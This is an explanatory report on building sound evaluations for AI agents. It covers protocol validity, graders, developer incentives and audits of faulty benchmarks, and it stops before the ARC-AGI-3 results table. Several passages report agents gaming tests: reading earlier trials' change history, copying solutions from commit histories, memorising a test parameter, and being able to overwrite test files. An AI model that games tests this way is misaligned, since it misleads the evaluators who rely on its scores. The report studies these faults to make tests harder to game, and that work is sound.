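# Evaluation pipelines for AI agents: repeatable tests, common standards and incentives

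## What an agent evaluation consists of, and where incentives enter

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take many actions, such as searching files, running programs, sending messages or moving money. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. In an agent evaluation, an evaluator gives the agent a task, lets it work, and scores the result. The evaluator may be the agent's own developer, a customer, a research group or a public body. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report from a workshop of more than 40 experts that the field has no agreed definition of "agent". They suggest treating agency as a matter of degree.

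An agent's score depends on the model, the software around it, the test environment and the scoring rules. It also depends on what the developer did knowing the test was coming, so agent evaluation is a problem of both measurement and incentives.

### From marking answers to testing agents

In the simplest test of a language model, the model responds to a prompt and a grader compares the response with an answer key. Testing an agent is different, as the example of an imaginary retailer shows. The retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests by chat. The agent can look up orders, read the refund policy, check a customer's identity, pay out up to $100 without staff approval, and send a confirmation. Before deploying the agent, the retailer tests it on 120 requests with five trials each, for a total of 600 trials. Several details are based on a worked example in *Demystifying evals for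 AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

If a model wrongly answers "Is this customer entitled to a refund?", the answer alone changes nothing. An agent that makes the same mistake while handling a refund also pays out money, closes the ticket and writes to the customer. Its next step starts from that altered state, so errors accumulate. If a refund takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets the whole refund right about 82% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. With twenty steps, the figure falls to about 67%.

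An agent may also reach a good result by a route that the person who wrote the task didn't think of. In a flight-booking problem from τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the test counted this as a failure. Anthropic advises evaluators that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took.

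That advice has a limit, because an agent can do harm on the way to a correct result. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer, notices, reverses the payment and pays the right one. The final ledger is correct, but the wrong customer has received a message about someone else's order. A grader that checks only the ledger would pass this trial. The retailer has to decide which steps matter in themselves, such as the identity check, and leave the agent free on the rest.

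### One trial, from clean state to score

Each of the 120 requests is a task, meaning a test case with defined inputs and success criteria. In one, a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked.

An evaluation harness, the program that runs the whole test, starts each trial by building a fresh copy of the environment, meaning everything the agent can observe or change. In the refund test, the environment consists of an order database, a payment ledger, a dummy mail server and a customer simulated by a second language model. The copy must be fresh because leftovers from earlier trials can help or hinder the agent. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of code changes left by previous trials. Similarly, a ledger that still held the last trial's payout would show the agent the right refund amount.

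The scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, then shows the model the customer's message and a list of tools. It carries out the tool call the model writes in reply, returns the result, and waits for the next call. This loop runs until the agent closes the ticket or reaches a limit, such as ten turns. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) calls the scaffold a "harness", as do many engineers, but that word can also mean the program that runs the test, so readers have to check which is meant.

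Throughout the trial the evaluation harness records every message, tool call and observation. The record is the trace. When the agent stops, graders turn the result into a score. A grader may be a program, a model or a person, and the refund test uses two programs and a model:

- One program reads the final state. It looks for a closed ticket, exactly $64 paid to the right account, and a confirmation in the mail server's log. El Filali and Bedar recommend the same check on the log, in place of asking the model whether it sent the email.
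- Another program searches the trace for an identity check before the payment, and for any payout above $100.
- A language model rates the tone of the conversation against written criteria.

The retailer counts the trial as a success if both programs pass it, and reports tone separately. The harness then wipes the environment and starts the next trial. Each request gets five trials because the same agent can succeed at it once and fail the next time.

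### The four parts of a protocol

Everything that fixes how a score comes about makes up the protocol of the test. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, write it as a set of four components:

P = {E, I, S, V}

E is the environment. I is the information flow, which covers what the agent can learn during the trial and what the evaluator withholds. In the refund test, the agent may read the policy and the customer's order, but not the file that lists the correct decision for each request. S is the scoring function, which assigns credit. V is the verification mechanism, which provides evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim the evaluator wants to make.

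The least obvious part of the definition is the separation of scoring (S) from verification (V). Suppose the retailer's scoring function gives one point for the right payout. An agent that approved every request would earn that point whenever a refund was deserved, without ever reading the policy. Verification consists of checks that would reveal this, such as including requests the agent ought to refuse, looking in the trace for signs that it consulted the policy, and confirming in a dry run that an agent that does nothing scores zero.

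The four components lead to a condition that Shao and colleagues call protocol validity. A score supports a claim about a capability only if the protocol keeps that capability necessary for success. If the refund agent can open the folder that holds the answer file, the test is no longer a valid test of applying a refund policy, even though the requests and the scoring rule haven't changed. The agent need not break any rule, because searching folders is ordinary work for an agent. The search is a shortcut only because of what the score is claimed to show. The misplaced file doesn't spoil every trial, since a run in which the agent never used it still measures what the retailer wanted to measure. Shao and colleagues had to go through 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks to find where agents had benefited from such openings.

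### Rules for people who respond to them

So far the refund agent has been treated as fixed, but in practice a developer builds it, usually knowing a good deal about how the retailer will score it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which rules a designer should choose when the people under those rules pursue their own interests and know things the designer does not. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed it, won the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics. *The Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, by Andrä and Broll, explains that Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and rules fixed in advance assign an outcome to every combination of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the bids are the messages, and the rules determine who gets the item and at what price.

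Private information is what a participant knows and the designer does not. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026), a game-theoretic study of model rankings, assumes that developers know how capable their models are while the test designer sees only scores. In the model presented in *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues), the evaluator can have private information too. The developer may have internal tests that the evaluator has never seen, and the evaluator holds a set of tasks that the developer can only guess at.

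Both papers describe evaluation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the others respond after seeing it. The evaluator leads by publishing the rules, the developer then decides what to build, and the scores and rewards follow. Commitment is essential because if the retailer could change the scoring after seeing the submissions, developers would prepare for possible changes as well as for the test.

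A small case with invented numbers shows how the rest of the vocabulary works. Two developers, A and B, each have an agent that handles 70% of real refund requests correctly. The retailer will give a contract worth 100 to whichever agent scores higher, and will split it if they tie. Each developer can do one of two things:

- *General improvement* costs 30 and raises success to 80%, on the test and in the shop alike.
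- *Practice for the test* costs 10. The developer trains the agent on requests that closely resemble the published ones. Its score on those rises to 88%, while its success in the shop stays at 70%.

Under one rule, the retailer publishes the 120 requests in advance. Under the other, it draws 120 new requests from its own mailbox after both developers have submitted, so practice raises the score only to 72%. The table shows A's payoff, which is its share of the contract minus its costs. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

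| Rule | A's choice | If B improves generally | If B practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published requests | General improvement | 20 | −30 |
| Published requests | Practice | 90 | 40 |
| Fresh requests | General improvement | 20 | 70 |
| Fresh requests | Practice | −10 | 40 |

A best response is the choice that gives a participant the highest payoff, given what the others do. With published requests, A's best response is to practise, whether B improves its agent generally (90 beats 20) or practises too (40 beats −30). The same holds for B, so both practise. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. The retailer gets an agent that scored 88% but handles 70% of its customers properly. With fresh requests, general improvement is each developer's best response whatever the other does, and the retailer gets the 80% agent. Each developer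 earns 20 instead of the 40 that joint practice would have earned, but neither can gain by being the only one to return to practice.

The fresh-request rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that a developer pursuing only its own profit does what the retailer wants. Strictly, the term applies to rules under which participants do best by reporting their private information truthfully. The looser sense, which also covers effort, is the useful one for evaluation.

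This result depends heavily on the numbers. If general improvement cost more than 50, the good equilibrium would disappear even with fresh requests, because either developer would do better to submit its agent unchanged and save the money. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more formal model. In that model, behaviour depends on the relative cost and effectiveness of improvement and manipulation, and moving the pass mark only shifts the points at which people switch between them. Papers in this literature commonly assume that practice costs less than improvement. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) also makes this assumption, and in its model both kinds of effort raise the test result but only improvement raises true quality.

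Practising for a test need not be dishonest. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a student facing a standardised test, who can learn the material, learn tricks specific to the format, or cheat. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish training on the test data from training on the kind of task the test contains, for instance on material that matches its format and marking criteria. Some of the second kind of training is useful, because an agent that has learned this retailer's refund forms will handle its refunds better.

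The retailer sees the score but not the mix of effort behind it. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, study this problem in human contests, using nearly 1,500 scripts from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. Stronger contestants put in more creative effort than weaker ones but not measurably more routine effort, and the final score still distinguished the two groups. In the paper's model, the score no longer distinguishes them once AI makes routine effort productive enough to crowd out creative effort. The contestants were people, so the study is at most suggestive about firms that build agents, but it does indicate that a score can be useful even when effort is hidden.

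### Three sources of a wrong score

Suppose an agent scores 88% on the retailer's test but 70% later in the shop. Measurement error, a faulty protocol and strategic behaviour could each have contributed to the gap, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Measurement error is the variation in results that remains when everyone is honest and the test works as designed. Model outputs vary from run to run, and El Filali and Bedar point out that small changes in sampling settings, or a different type of chip, can alter them further. A sample of 120 requests may also be easier than those the retailer usually receives. Using more requests, more trials and fixed settings can reduce the error, and a stated margin of uncertainty shows readers how much may remain.

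None of these can correct a faulty protocol, which gives the wrong answer consistently. If the refund grader accepts "64.00" but rejects "64", a thousand trials will only establish the wrong score more precisely. The error can be very large. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader penalised "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the faults in grading and tasks do not account for the whole difference. Faults can also inflate scores. Shao and colleagues describe a benchmark that gave full credit to an empty submission, although nobody was trying to exploit it. In such cases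 the evaluator has to test the scoring path directly. Where the agent builds a shortcut out of something it can reach, they recommend stronger isolation or a redesign of how the test generates tasks.

Strategic behaviour is different because the person responsible will adapt to the fix. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" for strategic actions that aim to raise a particular model's place on a leaderboard, a public ranking by score. Its main case is deliberately training on test datasets. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) note in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that leaderboards can also influence which capabilities developers invest in. Evaluators have interests too, although Truong and colleagues assume a benevolent one. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business from the developer might choose easy requests or report the best of several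 runs. The remedies here change what people stand to gain: fresh tasks, the same preparation for every submitted model, payment that does not depend on the result, and a second evaluator who can check the first.

These categories overlap somewhat. For example, publishing the 120 requests is a weakness in the protocol's information flow, and it also makes practice on them worthwhile for developers. The retailer can still narrow down which problem it has. If scores change when it repeats the test, there is measurement error. If the grader fails a solution known to be correct or passes an empty one, the grader is faulty. Neither check would detect a developer's practice on the published requests, because the agent would score about 88% on every repeat and the grader would work correctly. The retailer would discover the practice only by scoring the agent on requests it had never published.

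## Stating the claim and writing the tasks

The retailer should choose the requests for its refund test according to how it plans to use the score. El Filali and Bedar tie evaluation to decisions such as approving a deployment, widening what an agent may do, or rolling it back, and different decisions need different evidence. A retailer choosing between two agents needs to know which does better on its own requests, and a test that is somewhat too hard for both will still show that. A retailer about to release an agent needs to know whether it meets a fixed standard, and a test that is too hard can fail an agent that does. A public body deciding whether to restrict an agent that can break into computers needs to find out what the agent can do with good tools and plenty of time. One confirmed break-in shows that the agent can do it, while twenty failures may only mean that the set-up was poor.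 NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also begins with the objectives of a test.

### From a decision to a claim

Once the decision is clear, the evaluator writes down the claim that would justify it. Here are two claims about the refund agent:

- *Weak:* The agent handles refund requests reliably.
- *Testable:* On refund requests for orders up to $100 that reach this retailer by chat in English, the current version of the agent, with its present tools and a limit of ten turns, checks the customer's identity and reaches the outcome the refund policy requires at least 90% of the time. When a request doesn't qualify for a refund, the agent pays out at most 2% of the time.

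Almost any result could be consistent with the weak claim, because it leaves open whose requests count, what "handles" means and how often is "reliably". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, recommends stating the intended interpretation, the population, the protocol and the use in a decision before interpreting a difference in scores. The testable claim specifies the requests, the set-up and what counts as success. The retailer also states the decision, which is to release the agent if both figures hold. It bases the thresholds on its own business, so 90% might be what its staff achieve now.

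"Reaches the outcome the policy requires" still has to be turned into something a grader can observe. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) borrows a four-level scheme from the social sciences: a background concept, a systematised concept, a measurement instrument and the individual measurements. For the retailer, the background concept is being good at refunds. The systematised concept is an explicit list: find the order, check identity, apply the policy to the facts, pay the right amount, refuse requests that don't qualify, and pass anything above $100 to staff. The tasks and graders are the instrument, and each trial yields a measurement. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

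*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that model rankings were often only weakly correlated between safety benchmarks that share a concept. Skipping the definition may help explain this. When two tests disagree, one might be invalid, or both might be valid measures of different things with the same name, and a buyer can't tell which from the name alone.

A definition also allows the evaluator to check whether the tasks cover it. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, have experts fill in a form about who will use the system, what capability the test measures, and what each test case must contain or may vary. They tried it with social workers in US schools who use chatbots to prepare questions for teachers. One of their measures is coverage:

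Coverage(k) = 1 − (1/|G|) Σ p_k(n(g))

The sum runs over G, the set of groups of cases that the definition implies. n(g) is the number of tasks in group g, and p_k is a penalty that is largest for an empty group and shrinks as the group approaches k tasks. If the retailer wants five tasks for each of 12 kinds of refund request, and has none for gifts or split deliveries but all five for every other kind, then with a penalty of 1 for an empty group, coverage is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. The formula doesn't account for kinds of request that are missing from the definition.

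### Writing the tasks

The claim concerns requests that reach this retailer, so the tasks should be drawn at random from its mailbox. Anthropic advises teams that are just starting to collect 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, for instance from the support queue. Those tasks are good for improving an agent, but they over-represent failures, so they can't show how often it succeeds. The retailer should keep them separate from the random sample. Convenience sampling is common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which 27% of the benchmarks relied on it at least in part.

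A purely random draw can also include too few requests of the less common kind. If 15% of requests don't qualify for a refund, 120 tasks will include only about 18 of them, and a single task on which the agent always pays wrongly will add more than 5 percentage points to its error rate on those requests. The retailer can draw extra requests of this kind and then weight the results to match the actual mix. Without the weighting, an agent that gets 95% of qualifying requests right and 70% of the others would score 82.5% on an even mix, but about 91% on the retailer's actual mix.

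Each task then needs a written success condition, like the one the two grading programs check for the cracked kettle. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Anthropic reports that the research organisation METR found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grading required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

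A reference solution proves that someone can solve the task and that the graders accept a right answer. It has to use the agent's own tools. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, describe office tasks that told the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest or most open tasks. The search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff, so the agent couldn't solve these tasks, although anyone with direct access to the database could have. Replaying solutions automatically can also miss faulty tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how customer-service agents cope with users' emotions, replayed its solutions and also had all 580 tasks reviewed by hand, which found 101 that needed correction. A person then completed selected tasks that the models had failed in every trial.

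The opposite check is to run an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this for τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, ahead of the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. *ReIn* (2026), which reused τ-bench to study recovery from errors, removed tasks whose correct solution leaves the database unchanged. With other exclusions, that left 71 of 115 retail tasks. The retailer can't remove its refusal tasks, because refusals are part of its claim, but it can require the agent to look up the order and give the customer the correct reason.

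Experienced staff should also do the tasks, with the same tools, while the retailer records how long they take and how often they fail. The retailer might find, for example, that the test contains only two-minute requests when most of its costs come from half-hour ones. Unfinished attempts should stay in the record, since dropping them makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Human baselines are expensive, and some benchmarks lack them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

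Finally, people who didn't write the tasks should review them. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, ran each task three times with one model and examined those the model failed at least twice. This takes little effort and helps find tasks that are too strict or impossible. It misses tasks that are too easy to pass, so reviewers should also read some of the successes.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

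Zhu and colleagues brought many of these checks together in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 benchmarks that leading developers use or that won awards at conferences, on earlier reports of faults, and on their own experience. The checklist has three parts:

- *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Both shortcuts and impossible tasks violate this.
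- *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.
- *Reporting* covers what readers need to interpret a score, such as open data and code, known limitations, statistical uncertainty and baselines.

In the refund test, the misplaced answer file breaks task validity, while the grader that rejects "64" breaks outcome validity.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. Besides the fault in τ-bench, they measured these errors:

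| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input values but not their shapes or memory layouts | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena (web browsing) | Loose text matching and a model grader that nobody had validated | Scores overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
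| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer and 38% on τ-bench without doing the work, but these figures don't show that any published result was wrong by that much. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from the output of real agents, so they are better evidence of errors in reported scores.

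The checklist also helped during the construction of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. The grader had counted one type of attack as successful if a delay command appeared in the database log, whether or not the command had run. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The most detailed evidence on defective tasks concerns SWE-bench. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported problem from a public software project and checks the agent's fix with tests that came with the project's own fix. The agent sees neither those tests nor the project's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

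OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults survived this review. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality the description had left out.

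Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share is unknown, but it is at least 16% if the engineers' judgements were right. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrongly reported 59.4% as the share of all the benchmark's tasks. Because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, its audit was much better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect fixes.

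A faulty task can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the retraction. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the full set is broken, but the true figure could be higher because the 445 tasks that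 passed the filter did not get the same scrutiny.

A model can pass some of the "broken" tasks because their tests are so lenient that they accept an incomplete fix. The best model had scored 80.3% on the public tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, at least 8 points of its score must have come from tasks that the agent-assisted review judged broken, or 14 points by the engineers' count. It may have passed some of these through lucky guesses about what the tests required, and others by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

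OpenAI develops models that these benchmarks score, and The Decoder notes that the company may have a strategic interest in calling a benchmark contaminated, because leaked tasks can make rivals look better, especially open-source models. A developer that audits the tasks its own models fail is also likely to find reasons why their scores should be higher. But OpenAI published named examples that outsiders can check, and its second audit overturned its own earlier advice. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one outsider who audited the whole set reports that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts are roughly 23% and 25% when tasks with lenient tests are left out, so the audits are not far apart.

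### New tasks or a public benchmark

Both versions of SWE-bench took their tasks from the history of software projects, where developers had written the tests to check one particular change. OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. That costs more, so a retailer might reasonably ask whether it can use an existing test.

The nearest public benchmark is probably τ³-bench, the latest in the τ-bench family. Harbor's *tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking. It is ready to run, and the retailer could compare its results with other people's. But the retailer's claim is about its own policy and the retail tasks follow another shop's, so a good score would show only that the agent can apply that shop's policy. Tabassi and colleagues warn that general benchmarks may measure abstract competence unless evaluators adapt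 them to the deployment with help from domain experts.

Adopting a benchmark also takes work. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The rest had problems such as wrong answer keys, keys that contradicted the airline's policy, and travel dates that had already passed. A retailer that adopts a public benchmark should therefore run the reference-solution and do-nothing checks on it too. τ³-bench is probably best used here to narrow down a list of agents, with the final choice based on tasks from the retailer's own mailbox.

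How hard the tasks should be also depends on the purpose. El Filali and Bedar relay advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, to leave room for progress. This makes sense for tracking a field over several years, but a retailer with a 90% threshold needs tasks about as hard as its real requests.

### Correcting and retiring tasks

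Scores on a corrected benchmark are not directly comparable with scores on the original. Styles and Miller ran the same GPT-4 model on the old and corrected versions of WorkBench, and its score rose from 49% to 57%. The corrections changed the wording or answers of 56 of the 690 tasks and, together with changes to grading, affected about 14% of tasks. An evaluator who compares a new model's score on the corrected version with an old model's score on the original would mistake part of the difference for progress. Adding eight points to every old score would not solve this, since the faults may have affected stronger models less. It is better to run several agents, weak and strong, on both versions.

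A few rules make this easier:

- Don't change the tasks in the middle of a comparison. In *SEATauBench* (2026), a Southeast Asian adaptation of τ-bench, corrections stay separate from the current experiment. They enter a later run only if they could change how the task works or what final state counts as correct.
- Give the corrected set a new version number and keep the old one. The τ-bench maintainers did this in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, and marked the original as outdated.
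- Save traces and final states. If only the grader was wrong, the evaluator can grade the old trials again. If the task description or environment was wrong, it needs new trials.
- Publish results for each task, along with any exclusions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the 500 tasks, whereas OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score of 80% on 484 tasks could be anything from 77.4% to 80.6% on all 500. With results for each task, readers can compare models on the ones they share.
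- Decide what counts as a fault before seeing whose score will change.

Some tasks are worth keeping after they become too easy. Anthropic moves them to a regression suite, which developers rerun to check that an agent can still do what it used to do. A whole benchmark is ready to be retired when faults in its tasks cause most of the remaining failures. At the time of OpenAI's first audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. The leading model failed about 95 tasks, and OpenAI had found faults in about 82, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

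The retailer may also have to retire tasks when its policies change. If it extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, some of its answer keys will be wrong. It should rewrite those tasks under a new version number and also report the score on the unaffected tasks, so that it can still compare the agent with its earlier versions.

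## Fixing the scaffold, environment and budget

Suppose the retailer runs one model twice on its 120 requests. In the first run, the scaffold shows the model the whole conversation at every turn. In the second, it drops everything older than three turns, so the agent loses the order number, asks for it again, and often reaches the ten-turn limit with the ticket still open. The second score is lower although the model is the same. Each score therefore measures a configuration, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, environment and limits. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work by typing commands, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the model, interface, scaffold, runtime and environment jointly shape what such an agent does.

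### Model, prompts and scaffold

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much the configuration matters. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. All 21,730 trials used the same evaluation harness and together cost about $40,000.

Most of the scaffolds were specific to one benchmark, but the team also built a generalist scaffold that kept the same prompts and tools across benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the team compared two specialised scaffolds, BrowserUse and SeeAct. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, and OpenAI's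 models did better in SeeAct. Testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

The best-known finding is that higher reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Most configurations also ran only once, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If effort had no effect, about half of the 36 comparisons would come out lower by chance. The data support the claim that extra reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models, but they don't show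 that it hurt.

"High" effort also meant different things for different models. For the Claude models, it allowed 4,096 tokens (word fragments). OpenAI doesn't publish its figure. Evaluators should record how many reasoning tokens each trial used as well as the name of the setting.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify it either. Kapoor and colleagues report that on the day a newer version of DeepSeek R1 was released, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old name. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosts, could answer one call with a 4-bit version of a model and the next with an 8-bit version by default. The retailer should request a dated version where the provider offers one, name the host, and log the dates of the run.

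Agents get instructions from both the task and the scaffold, and these can conflict. The instructions in AssistantBench, another web benchmark, were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation for abstaining, which lowered their scores. The worked examples in the prompt of τ-bench's official few-shot scaffold included real test tasks. The team discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, which they then discarded. So the evaluator needs to save the full text that reaches the model, including tool descriptions and examples.

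### Container, hardware and network

Evaluators usually start each trial from a container image, a saved copy of the operating system, programs and files. El Filali and Bedar count this starting state, including caches and mock services, as part of the input. In the refund test, the starting state should also include the system date. If that date is a month late, the agent will refuse returns that the answer key allows.

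Hardware limits can affect scores even when every file is identical. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processor power and memory. Anthropic's system killed a container the moment it exceeded that amount, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated short spikes. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

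Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap, keeping the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

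Almost 4 of those 6 points came after the threefold mark, where infrastructure errors had only 1.6 points left to fall. Up to that mark, extra memory mainly prevented crashes, and most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond it, agents could use previously impossible approaches. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with the standard library and aren't affected, so the memory limit affects which AI model looks better.

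Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but it hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. The effect is also smaller on some benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends giving each task's container a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The gap between the two should be small enough that scores at each level don't differ detectably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition (p = 0.40). But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, and the observed spread over that range was just under 2 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

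Network access can have a larger effect. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, restricted internet access and sealed the projects' change histories on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These are a vendor's own figures, and because Cursor made both changes together, they don't show how much of the drop came from restricting internet access. The refund agent needs only its order database, payment ledger and mail server, so the retailer can block everything else and list the permitted addresses.

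### Context management and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long trial the scaffold has to select what to keep. That selection had an unusually large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The scores reflect how few actions an agent needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used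 compaction, which summarises a long history so that the agent can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, here retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the non-public games:

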